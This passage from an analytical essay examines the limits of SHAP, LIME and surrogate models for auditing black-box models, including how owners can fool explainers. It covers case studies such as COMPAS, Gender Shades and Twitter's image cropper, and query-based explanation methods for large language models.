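The theorems therefore show a weakness of attributions, not of querying itself. SHAP reduces thousands of answers to one number per input, and very different sets of answers can produce the same number. Direct queries avoid this problem, but the outsider must first choose a specific question, and a question about many inputs at once can still take too many queries to be practical.

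### Inputs that move together

Even direct answers can mislead if they concern people who don't exist. Suppose, as in the discussion of partial dependence, that x2 and x3 are always equal among real applicants. Three different formulas then give every real applicant the same score. If the outsider uses real applicants as the background sample, SHAP nevertheless gives different values for someone with x2 = x3 = 1:

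| Formula | Shapley value of x2 | Shapley value of x3 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2·x3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| x1 + x2² | 2/3 | 0 |
| x1 + x3² | 0 | 2/3 |

The differences come entirely from queries about impossible applicants, such as one with x2 = 1 and x3 = −0.4. The values describe the formulas correctly, but an outsider might conclude from them that the lender judges real people by x2 and not by x3, and no decision about a real person supports that conclusion. Günther and colleagues similarly prove that when two inputs are always equal, changing the model only where there are no data can change the SHAP values without changing any real prediction.

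Whether this is an error depends on the outsider's purpose. If the service accepts an application with x2 = 1 and x3 = −0.4, an attacker who queries it learns a real fact about the service that they may be able to use. A journalist who wants to know how the lender treats the public learns nothing useful from the same query.

Real inputs are rarely identical, but many are correlated. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) still lists unrealistic probes among the common failures of attribution methods, along with sensitivity to the baseline and disagreement between methods.

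Correlation between inputs can also make an outsider's ranking of them out of date once the model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that retraining on the same data with a different random seed can reverse the ranking of two correlated inputs, and reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. That figure needs independent confirmation. The preprint wrongly describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, since SHAP has both.

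### Copies that agree for different reasons

A surrogate trained only on real applicants could learn any of the three formulas and reach 100% fidelity. Suppose it learns x1 + x2², while the lender uses x1 + x2·x3. For a refused applicant with x1 = −0.2 and x2 = x3 = 0, the surrogate predicts that raising x2 alone to 0.5 will bring the score to 0.05 and get her the loan. In the lender's model, her score stays at −0.2.

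Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found such differences between models trained on real data. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ markedly even when they agreed. On a German credit dataset, the researchers used a tree-based model to generate various counterfactuals for a typical person, and fewer than half of these also changed a logistic regression's decision. On breast-cancer data, a linear regression and a random forest had similar error rates, but the linear regression had many counterfactuals that changed a single input and the random forest had none.

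The researchers trained the two models in each pair separately on the same data, so neither was a surrogate for the other. A surrogate trained on the target's own answers might match its reasons better. Still, the results show that agreement on outputs, even at 94%, doesn't establish agreement on reasons. An outsider can guard against this by testing each finding from the surrogate on the target, which takes one query for a counterfactual.

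### Rules that no query reaches

An outsider can also miss a behaviour altogether. Suppose the lender's model has an extra rule that affects one applicant in 10,000. With 5,000 random queries, enough for the larger Sobol analysis, the outsider has a 61% chance of never seeing the rule applied. He would need about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A surrogate that missed only this rule would still have a fidelity of at least 99.99%.

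A cleverer search may not help, because in a tree-based model the surrounding scores may give no sign of the rule. The guarantee for direct queries doesn't apply either, since it assumes that scores change gradually. SHAP is no better at finding such rules. Günther and colleagues point out that an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the overall average and on the scores of cases that share at least one input value with her. A deep enough tree can confine unusual behaviour to regions that contain no such cases.

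Here the owner's access is an advantage, because a program that reads the model's splits can find the rule without having to guess an applicant the rule affects.

### When the owner deceives the outsider

So far the owner has done nothing to mislead anyone. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how an owner could use the unrealistic probes of these methods to hide discrimination. The owner builds two models, a biased one for real people and an innocent one for probes, and trains a third model to tell real records from artificial ones:

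e(x) = biased(x) if x looks real, and innocent(x) otherwise

The detector works because probes are easy to recognise. When Slack and colleagues plotted records of criminal defendants together with LIME's altered copies of them, the two groups were clearly different.

They tested the construction on these defendants, on US communities and on German loan applicants. The biased model always used only race or gender. The innocent model used an unrelated input or, for the loans, the instalment rate as a percentage of income. The table shows how often the construction succeeded when the innocent model used one input, and how often the combined model made the same decision as the biased one on real cases.

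| Data | Innocent input ranked first by LIME | Sensitive input displaced from first place in SHAP | Same decisions as the biased model, LIME version | Same decisions, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

The owner could deceive LIME without giving up any biased decisions, but deceiving SHAP meant giving up as many as a quarter of them, because the detector mistook some real people for probes. When the innocent model used two inputs, race lost first place in SHAP's ranking in only 67% of cases for the defendants and 71% for the communities. Models built to deceive LIME didn't deceive SHAP, so an outsider who compared the two methods would have had some protection.

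Outsiders can also test for the deception directly. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) describes a test for an auditor who receives only labels but has some real records. The auditor compares the model's label for each input with its labels for the most similar real records. If the explanation method's probes match their neighbours much less closely than real records do, the model is probably treating probes differently.

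In the experiments, the difference between probes and real records separated every deceptive model from every honest one, given a suitable threshold. For SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 worked. For LIME, only thresholds from 0.11 to 0.12 did, so an auditor setting one in advance could easily miss that range. The evidence is also thin, with only three honest and five deceptive models per explanation method, all based on simple rules. A complicated but honest model might behave oddly on unrealistic probes and cause false alarms.

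Carmichael and Scheirer also repaired the explanations by discarding suspicious probes and drawing new ones. On the data about defendants, this revealed that race was an important factor. Other researchers have altered LIME or SHAP to generate more realistic probes, and defences against the same attack, such as *SHLIME* (2025), were still appearing in 2025. But the auditor's test needs real records, which an outsider with only query access may not have.

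### Explanations between opponents

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so whoever provides the explanation can choose among many plausible ones. The provider selects the explanation method, its settings and the reference data, and can often choose between equally accurate models. When a bank explains a refusal to a customer who may contest it, the bank has an incentive to make the choices that suit it.

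The lender could do this with the applicant at (0.5, 1, 1). If it computes Shapley values relative to a single reference case at (0, 1, 0), x2 gets 0 and x3 gets 1. With a reference case at (0, 0, 1), the two values swap. Both reference cases have a score of 0 and neither is obviously wrong, so the lender can choose which input appears to matter. It has similar freedom with counterfactuals. On the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

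This argument weakens explanations the owner releases more than ones the outsider computes. An outsider who computes his own chooses the method and the reference case, so the owner can influence the result only through the model. But the outsider still has many plausible explanations and no true one to compare them with. If an examiner can query the model, Bordt and colleagues advise her to ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing outcomes between groups on data she chooses. They leave open how many legally relevant properties she could establish this way.

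Their advice also works well against the model constructed by Slack and colleagues. The owner wants to discriminate against real people, so the model must discriminate on realistic applications. An examiner who submits such applications will see the discrimination in the decisions, however the model responds to LIME's probes.

### When a partial picture is enough

Errors in the outsider's picture matter little to an attacker who wants a single favourable decision, because he needs one exploitable regularity and not a true account of the whole model. Suppose his surrogate suggests ten ways to get an application approved and nine of them are wrong. He can try all ten with ten queries and use the one that works, without knowing why it works or what the model does with anyone else. The attackers in Lowd and Meek's experiments likewise got past spam filters without learning all the weights.

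This reply holds only if the attacker can test his idea before acting on it, or can fail without much harm. If each attempt is a real loan application under his own name, nine refusals may hurt him more than the tenth approval helps. A pattern he found last month may also have disappeared if the owner has since retrained the model.

Someone who copies a model to avoid paying for its predictions needs to capture more than one regularity, but his copy doesn't have to use the model's formula. Suppose the model computes x1 + x2·x3, and x2 and x3 were equal in all the cases used to train the copy. A copy that computes x1 + x2² will give the same predictions as the model for customers who resemble those cases. Its predictions will be wrong once x2 and x3 begin to differ.

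The evidence an investigator needs depends on what she claims. One pair of realistic applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic but get different decisions is enough to show that the model sometimes discriminates. To say how often it discriminates, she needs a representative sample of applicants. She can't show that it never discriminates, however many pairs she tests, because a rule that rarely applies might affect someone she didn't test.

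The reply fails altogether if the outsider wants to predict decisions across the whole range of applicants or advise applicants on what to change. Errors that would waste only one of an attacker's queries lead to wrong predictions and bad advice in these uses. The reply also can't establish that the outsider knows the model better than its owner in general. Knowing one regularity may be enough to cause a loss, even if the owner could predict the rest of the model's decisions better.

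## Have outsiders understood deployed models better than their owners did?

Hall's claim depends on owners not knowing how their own models behave, which is hard to establish from outside. When an outsider publishes a surprising finding, the owner may have had no way to discover it, may never have checked, or may have known it and said nothing. Telling these possibilities apart requires evidence of what the owner knew beforehand or did afterwards, and the famous cases offer less of it than one might expect.

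### A secret risk score

COMPAS is a commercial questionnaire and scoring program that US courts and jails use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the calculations secret. According to ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Machine Bias*, the company shared only the basics of the formula, including that education and employment count. Hall's O'Reilly essay cites ProPublica's work on COMPAS as an example of training a surrogate model on outside data that can be matched to a model's predictions.

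ProPublica couldn't query COMPAS with inputs of its choice, so it used a public-records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published alongside the investigation, describes how the reporters kept only the pretrial assessments and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They treated a medium or high rating as a prediction that the person would be arrested again within two years, then checked whether that had happened.

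| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated medium or high, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

The first two rows differ greatly between the groups and the last row only slightly. These results are compatible. In the data behind the table, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. When those rates differ, a score can't have equal values for both groups in all three rows unless it produces no false alarms. Northpointe used its own definition of fairness to reject the charge of bias. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in the journal *Federal Probation*, also concluded that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS to be racially biased.

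ProPublica also fitted a logistic regression that predicted the rating from race, age, sex, prior offences, the current charge and any later arrest. The regression gives a 17.9% chance of a medium or high rating for a white man between 25 and 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no later arrest, and a 25.9% chance for an otherwise identical Black man. ProPublica based its statement that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score on this difference.

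ProPublica's data also contained too many reoffenders. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off correctly to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. The error inflates the last row of the table but leaves the first two largely unchanged, because each of those is calculated only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders.

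Whether Northpointe already knew this is uncertain. ProPublica quotes a study by the company that had compared COMPAS's accuracy by race. For pairs of people in which only one reoffends, it measured how often COMPAS gives that person the higher score, and reported 69% for white and 67% for Black defendants. This measure doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error in the table. The company may have calculated those error rates without publishing them, or it may never have calculated them.

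Broward County, which used the COMPAS risk score, may have known less about it than Northpointe, the company that built it. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high rating reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, which suggests that it knew the sexes differed, but the county didn't use that version.

### Recovering the age curve

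Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to recover part of the formula itself. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the score for violent reoffending with an equation:

violence score = −w·age − w·(age at first arrest) + w·(history of violence) + w·(education and work) + w·(history of non-compliance)

Each w stands for a different secret weight. If the equation is right, every additional year of age lowers the score by the same amount.

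An outsider with query access could check in minutes whether the effect of age is linear by submitting the same questionnaire with ages of 20, 40 and 60. If it is, the score at 40 will lie halfway between the other two. Rudin and colleagues only had real defendants' records, in which other answers varied along with age, so they needed an indirect argument.

They assumed that each input adds a separate term to the score and that nothing except the two ages can lower it. They also assumed that, for most ages, the records include somebody with the lowest possible value on everything else. That person's score consists only of the age terms. The lowest scores at each age should therefore show how the score depends on age, even though the other inputs are correlated with age and many are missing from the data.

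These lowest scores fell with age along a curve, steeply at first and then more slowly. The general score fell by about 0.056 per year of age until 33, by 0.032 until 50, and by 0.021 after that. It would fall by 0.94 between 20 and 40 but by only 0.56 between 40 and 60. The curve for violence bends more sharply, with the score falling by 0.205 a year before 22 and by 0.025 a year after 48.

This is good evidence against the published equation, but it depends on assumptions that Rudin and colleagues could only partly check. They had data for 4 of the 26 questionnaire items behind the general score and 11 of the 26 behind the violence score, and none on education, work or drug use. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify the reconstruction.

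Rudin and colleagues also disputed ProPublica's conclusion about race. After subtracting the estimated effect of age from each score, they trained several models to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Including race barely improved the predictions. For the general score, the best model's typical error was 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. They hypothesised that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

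The dependence may be stronger than "weakly" suggests. Suppose half the defendants are Black, the score gap between the two halves is constant, and the other inputs contain no information about race. A drop in error from 0.520 to 0.506 then implies a gap of about 0.24 points, as large as the effect of a four-year age difference among young defendants. If the other inputs contain information about race, the gap must be larger. The gap could still come from the missing answers about work and education rather than from race itself, so this rough calculation doesn't prove ProPublica right either.

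ProPublica's published regression sorts defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so one of Rudin and colleagues' objections, that it assumed a linear effect of age, is mistaken. But the regression treats everyone from 18 to 24 alike, although Rudin and colleagues estimate that the violence score falls by 0.92 between those ages. Black defendants in Broward County tend to be younger than white ones, so the regression could still attribute some of the effect of age to race.

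### The company's reply

In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues respond to Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, who had replied on behalf of Northpointe. Jackson and Mendoza called the equation in the guide "clearly informal" and said that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that the company does transform age in some non-linear way. They also objected that an equation doesn't look like an informal description.

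In their reply, Jackson and Mendoza also corrected the outsiders, pointing out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with arrests, the pattern for criminal history became somewhat clearer. Another common mistake is to describe COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs. After an article did so in January 2018, equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 questionnaire items assess a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues still described COMPAS as based on 137 variables later that year, but conceded in 2020 that the violence score uses at most 26.

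The outsiders apparently learned something about the age curve that Northpointe already knew. Its documentation was as wrong as the lender's in the running example, but the lender's staff believed theirs. Northpointe's response suggests that its staff knew the guide was incomplete and didn't consider that a problem. The company's correction about arrests shows that it also knew a basic fact about the inputs that a careful outside team had got wrong.

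The reconstruction also revealed something the owner may not have known. Rudin and colleagues found people with long or serious criminal records who had very low scores. One man with convictions or charges for cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery had the lowest score possible. If only age can lower the score, such cases should rarely occur unless someone entered the data wrongly or left something out. The researchers couldn't tell whether these cases were errors. Northpointe or the sheriff's office could have checked by comparing each questionnaire with the person's record, but nothing in the exchange shows whether either did.

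The answer depends on which organisation counts as the owner. Jackson and Mendoza said that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its risk variables, logic and scoring processes, but that doesn't mean an agency's staff had studied them. Rudin and colleagues report that Broward County made pretrial decisions with a score designed for parole. If true, this was a basic misunderstanding by the organisation responsible for those decisions.

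An agency's knowledge also goes out of date, even if the formula stays the same, because error rates depend on who is in the jail. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 University of New Mexico study, argues for continual revalidation for this reason. The study credits the jail's previous validation, from 2020, to a Jackson and a Mendoza, apparently the same two people who replied for Northpointe. If so, the jail had relied for years on the vendor's assessment of its own product.

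### Faces that the benchmarks left out

Unlike ProPublica, Buolamwini and Gebru (*Gender Shades*, 2018) could query the models they studied. They tested three commercial services, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, that label a photographed face as male or female. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. They compared each service's labels with the correct ones, which takes 3,810 queries at one per portrait per service.

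The worst error rate was 34.7%, for women with darker skin. No service exceeded 0.8% for men with lighter skin. The portraits include about 270 darker-skinned women, so chance could move the 34.7% by around six percentage points either way, far too little to explain the difference.

This method is simpler than any of the techniques in the earlier sections. Buolamwini and Gebru needed pictures with known answers and a reason to compare these particular groups, but they didn't need to vary the inputs systematically, train a surrogate or compute explanations. Their results show where the services failed but not what in the pictures caused the failures. The link with skin type could have come from lighting, hairstyle or something else that differs between the groups.

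A vendor that tested on the standard collections of the time could easily have missed the problem. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, only 4.4% of the people were women with darker skin. A classifier that got 34.7% of them wrong would lose about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy on IJB-A. On the parliamentary portraits, where such women make up 21.3%, it would lose 7.4 points. Similarly, the lender's documentation in the running example went uncorrected because its rule worked well for most applicants a lender might check.

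Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and found that all three vendors had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Overall error on the portraits had fallen by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points. Microsoft said it had expanded its training and benchmarking data, collected new data and improved the classifier, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones*. The company claimed that error rates for people with darker skin fell by a factor of up to 20.

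A company that can reduce an error so much within months could probably have found it earlier. Microsoft revised its benchmarking data as well as its training data, which suggests that its old tests didn't adequately cover these faces. But this evidence is indirect, since some employees may have known about the problem but lacked the authority or budget to fix it. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when the study came out, so at least one person inside the company knew of the failure while the old product was presumably still on sale. The line between outsider and owner is therefore less clear for Microsoft than the usual account of the study implies.

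The services may also have improved less on ordinary photographs than on the official portraits used in the audit. The vendors knew which kind of portrait the auditors had used, and those portraits show people facing the camera in good light.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit, *Gender Shades*, had not covered. For darker-skinned women, Amazon's error rate was 31.37% and Kairos's was 22.50%. *Gender Shades* had been public for about six months by then, and either company could easily have repeated its test. Of these cases, this is the best evidence that an owner may not check its own model even after an outsider has shown competitors exactly what to look for. It isn't conclusive, because Amazon and Kairos may have run the test and been slow to act on the results.

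### An image cropper with published code

Twitter cropped pictures for display around the point that a model predicted would attract a viewer's eye. In 2020, users posted pictures containing a Black face and a white face, and complained that the crop tended to keep the white one. They queried the model one picture at a time, without a systematic sample.

Twitter's own researchers then tested the model systematically. For *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) combined pictures of people from different groups and recorded whom the model favoured. They found a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white people over Black people, and an 8% difference in favour of women over men. Twitter published the results and code, and largely stopped cropping pictures automatically. In this case outsiders noticed the problem first, but the owner measured it more carefully.

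In August 2021, Twitter offered prizes to people who could find other harms in the same model. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won first prize. He generated artificial faces and altered them step by step to see which changes raised the model's prediction of how much attention a face would attract. The predictions tended to rise as he made the faces slimmer, younger, lighter or warmer in skin tone, and smoother. This is sensitivity analysis, but he varied recognisable traits of a face instead of single inputs, as the earlier methods did. Changing one trait of a generated face may change others too, so the method doesn't perfectly separate traits such as skin tone and apparent age.

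Kulynych's entry went beyond Twitter's published analysis, which had concentrated on race and gender, so it is a plausible example of an outsider learning something the owner didn't know. But he had the published code and could run the model as often as he liked on his own computer. His entry shows what a new investigator can add when given the same access as the owner, and is little evidence of whether someone limited to queries could have done the same with a realistic number of them.

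The security researchers who studied a commercial email filter in 2019 are a closer match to Hall's attacker. They used the scores the filter returned in message headers to train an imitation of it. The imitation revealed patterns that helped them write messages that scored better, but the public vulnerability record (CVE-2019-20634) doesn't show whether the filter's developers already understood those patterns.

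### Evidence from inside organisations

Cases like these can't show that owners are often ignorant of how their models behave, because people mostly publish the audits that found something. Judging how common the problem is requires studying owners directly. Several researchers did this around 2020, when deployed models and the tools for examining them were quite different from today's.

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed people at 28 organisations about attacks on machine-learning systems. Of these organisations, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems. This supports Hall's suspicion that few owners were using an attacker's techniques on their own models. It is weaker evidence about what owners knew, because an organisation without security tools could still understand its model's ordinary behaviour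 well.

Having the tools doesn't guarantee understanding either. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using explanation tools, including SHAP, and surveyed 197 more. Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and many trusted the tools too readily. Some took the existence of a polished chart as a reason to believe the model was sound.

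This study is the most direct evidence here for the premise about owners, because it tested whether the kind of people who build models could interpret them. But the researchers supplied the model, and a team that has worked on its own model for two years might do much better. An outsider who ran SHAP on predictions obtained through queries would presumably make the same mistakes, so the study is a reason to expect less understanding from both owners and outsiders.

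D'Amour, Heller and colleagues identified a different reason why owners may not know how their models will behave in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained groups of models with the same data and procedure, changing only the random seed, the number that determines arbitrary choices such as the parameters' starting values. The models within a group did about equally well on ordinary test data but differed much more on "stress tests", such as blurred photographs or, for models that detect eye disease, pictures from a type of camera that wasn't used for the training data.

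The same could happen to the lender. If x2 and x3 are always equal in its data, no test on those data can distinguish x2·x3 from x2², and the random seed might decide which one training produces. An applicant whose x2 and x3 differ could find out with a few queries which one the lender's model uses.

Underspecification therefore explains how competent owners can run every customary test and still not know how their models behave. Their knowledge can also become outdated, since a lender that retrains its model may have to relearn its behaviour. However, the people who ran the stress tests had full access, and an owner could have done the same. The experiments show that ordinary testing is insufficient, but they don't show that outsiders will do better.

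Published research also pays less attention to the people who build models than to those who use their output. In *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) considered more than 300 papers on explanation methods in computer security and classified 75. They found that 58% of the reviewed work aimed to help people who use a model's output, such as analysts, and only 22.3% supported its designers. They describe the designer's role as "particularly minimized" and provide a tutorial in which designers use explanations to find features that a model shouldn't rely on. Some of these explanations help, but others could lead a designer to the wrong conclusion.

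A count of papers is weak evidence about practice, because companies can examine their models without publishing anything, and designers can use methods invented for analysts. None of these four studies can be used to estimate how many organisations in 2026 poorly understand the models they run.

### Unable to know, or unwilling to look

The cases differ considerably in what they reveal about the owner:

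| Finding | Outsider's access | Evidence about the owner | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: non-linear effect of age | Scores from public records | The company said its guide omitted transformations | Knew, didn't publish |
| COMPAS: errors by race | Scores from public records | The company had compared another measure by race | Unclear |
| COMPAS: suspiciously low scores | Scores from public records | None | Could have checked |
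| Face services: errors for darker-skinned women | Queries | New versions within seven months | Didn't look, or didn't act |
| Amazon and Kairos: the same errors | Queries | The test was already public | Didn't look, or didn't act |
| Image cropper: slimness, age and skin tone | The model's code | Published analysis covered race and gender | Hadn't looked |
| Email filter: patterns in its scores | Returned scores | None | Unclear |

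In each of these cases, the owner could have reproduced the outsider's finding, usually with less effort. Northpointe had the formula, and the other owners had their models' parameters, their training data and as many queries as they wanted. Rudin and colleagues had to infer the age curve from the lowest scores of about a hundred people, whereas a Northpointe employee could have read it in the code.

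Of all owners, those who rent a model come closest to being unable to know how it behaves. A bank that uses another company's scoring service, or a firm that builds on a hosted language model, may see no more of the model's parameters than its own customers do. It can still send queries, and it has records of real cases that an outsider usually lacks. Amazon customers who couldn't download their own models in 2016 were in this position.

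Owners sometimes lack the data, the idea or the incentive needed to find their models' errors. To find the errors that *Gender Shades* reported, a vendor needed faces labelled by skin type, and the existing collections contained few darker-skinned women. But two researchers assembled a suitable collection from government websites. The vendors most likely lacked the idea that comparing results by skin type mattered, or an incentive to do it. An outsider who belongs to an affected group, or who has been refused a loan, may have both the idea and the incentive to look for such errors.

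An owner can use logs to see how the model behaves on the people it serves, which an outsider cannot learn from any number of queries. Logs might also reveal what an outsider has been investigating. A vendor that noticed thousands of portraits of parliamentarians arriving from one account could have worked out that someone was running an audit, but it is unknown whether any vendor noticed.

None of these studies measured what both outsiders and owners knew about the same model. Kaur and colleagues tested data scientists but no outsiders for comparison, and the auditors tested models but not the people who ran them. Northpointe's reply to Rudin and colleagues comes closest, because there an owner responded to outsiders about the same model. The reply showed that Northpointe knew more about its model than its documentation had disclosed.

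## Do the same methods work on large language models?

Suppose the lender drops its formula and rents a large language model that another company runs. An applicant writes a 100-word letter, the lender adds its instructions, and the model writes a recommendation to approve or refuse. An outsider can adapt most of the earlier methods to learn what the recommendation depends on, but faces several new difficulties.

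The letter has no x1, x2 or x3, so he must decide whether to treat words, sentences or facts as the inputs. He can delete or replace a word, but he can't raise it by 0.1. The service returns text instead of a score. That text may differ when he sends the same letter twice, because a language model usually picks each next token (a word or part of a word) at random, using probabilities it has computed. Copying the full model would also take far more than the 466 queries that were enough for a formula with 30 inputs.

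Researchers have studied these methods much less on language models than on tables and images. Oksuz and colleagues call the evidence on text and language-model interfaces sparse, and the attacks they compare target tables, images, graphs and sensor readings. Most of the evidence below therefore concerns explanations that outsiders compute themselves.

### Replacing one word at a time

Suppose the model recommends approval for a letter 80% of the time. Two answers to that same letter will disagree 32% of the time, so an outsider who changes a word and gets a single refusal has learned almost nothing about whether the word mattered.

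Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, deal with this by comparing sets of answers. Their procedure collects 40 answers to the original prompt, replaces one word with a near-synonym, and collects 40 answers to the new version. A separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The effect of the new word is

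E = 2A − B − C

where A is the average distance between an original answer and a new one, B the average distance between two original answers, and C the average distance between two new ones. Subtracting B and C removes the variation that comes from randomness alone.

For the lender, we can set the distance between two answers to 0 if they make the same recommendation and 1 otherwise. If the new word cuts the approval rate from 80% to 50%, then A = 0.5, B = 0.32 and C = 0.5, so E = 0.18. If the rate stays at 80%, E is 0, apart from sampling error. To check whether chance could explain the result, the program shuffles the 80 answers between the two groups 500 times and counts how often E is at least as large as the original value.

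Testing three synonyms for each word in a 100-word letter takes 40 × 301 = 12,040 answers. Changing one input at a time in a 30-input scoring model took 151 queries.

When Rauba and colleagues applied the method to a contract, the answers depended most on words such as "agreement" and "California". On a patient's notes, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect. They took this as confirmation that the model was stable, which is too strong a conclusion because a test with too few answers can miss a real effect. In the lender's case, 40 answers per version would usually reveal a fall in approvals from 80% to 50%, but would usually miss a fall to 75%. Detecting the smaller fall four times out of five would take about 1,100 answers per version.

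They also compared how seven language models ranked the words of a prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It was 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and no pair exceeded 0.44. Either the models depend on quite different words or the rankings contain a lot of noise. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 stabilised as the number of answers grew, which is some evidence against noise. Running the method twice on the same model would be a better test.

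Rewording a whole sentence is harder to study than replacing a word. Rauba and colleagues leave it to future work, partly because several changes at once can shift the prompt's meaning, in which case a different answer may be correct.

### Removing parts of the prompt

To compute Shapley values, the outsider must remove inputs in every combination. In one experiment, *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gave gpt-4.1-mini a list of a hypothetical patient's symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. Each symptom was one input. The value of a set of symptoms was the similarity between two embeddings, one of the model's answer given only those symptoms and one of its answer given the full list.

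Ten symptoms form 1,024 sets, so the calculation takes 1,024 answers if the program stores and reuses each one, and 10,240 if it queries the model again every time a set comes up. Leaving out each symptom once takes only 11 answers. Naudot and colleagues also tried a compromise that computes Shapley values within a sliding window of three neighbouring symptoms, which needs at most 64 answers.

When a model's answers are random, Shapley values are no longer guaranteed to add up to the total, which is one of their attractions. They normally do because the model's answer for each intermediate set is added once and subtracted once. If the program queries the model again each time, the two answers will often differ and won't cancel. Storing and reusing the answers restores the sum, but the values then describe one particular series of random draws, and a second run may give different values. Naudot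 and colleagues acknowledge that stored answers can make a model look less random than it is.

Another guarantee is that an input that never changes the measured output gets a value of 0. This still holds in theory, but it rarely applies when a model's answers vary randomly, because the measured output nearly always changes a little. An irrelevant symptom will therefore usually get some credit or blame.

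In the experiment, the version with stored answers agreed most consistently with the full calculation, and leaving out one symptom at a time agreed least consistently. This evidence is limited because the full calculation itself depended on random draws, and the researchers used only one model, to illustrate their theory.

The choice of similarity measure can also mislead. "We recommend approval" and "We cannot recommend approval" share a topic and most of their words, so their embeddings may be close. An outsider who cares about the decision would do better to ask for a one-word answer and count the approvals. The language model is then a classifier whose labels can vary randomly, so the earlier methods apply, with more queries per input.

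### Finding parts that work together

Two sentences in the letter may matter only in combination, as x2 and x3 did. A prompt with 100 inputs contains about 75 million groups of five, so the outsider can't test them all. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier method, SPEX, needs about 20,000 model runs to find interactions among up to five of 100 inputs. The paper's own method gave equally faithful explanations with about a tenth as many runs.

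ProxySPEX hides random subsets of the inputs, records the model's output for each, and fits a surrogate made of many small decision trees. It then extracts the interactions between inputs from the trees. This works because the interactions tend to be nested. In two tasks, when a group of inputs was important, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member were important too.

The lender's old formula had no such nesting because neither x2 nor x3 had an effect on average, which is why a shallow tree failed on it. Interactions are easier to detect when deleting text. If two sentences help an applicant only when both are present, deleting either one removes the benefit, so each has a visible effect of its own.

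On average, ProxySPEX reproduced the models' outputs roughly 15% to 25% more faithfully than a weighted sum of single inputs. According to Butler and colleagues, earlier tests found that SHAP values could do worse than predicting the average output every time. The largest language models in their experiments had about 8 billion parameters. ProxySPEX used numerical outputs, such as the probability that the model assigned to its original answer. An outsider who receives only text would have to estimate these numbers from repeated answers.

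| Method | Model runs for 100 inputs | Output it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out each input once | 101 | Text |
| Shapley values in windows of three | 784 | Text |
| ProxySPEX | About 2,000 | A number |
| Three synonyms per word, 40 answers each | 12,040 | Text |
| SPEX | About 20,000 | A number |
| Shapley values from all sets | About 10^30 | Text |

The run counts in the first two rows are based on one answer per version of the prompt. With 40 answers per version, they would rise to 4,040 and 31,360. Naudot and colleagues add that reasoning models make every run more expensive because they write long intermediate text before they answer.

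### Explaining one model with another

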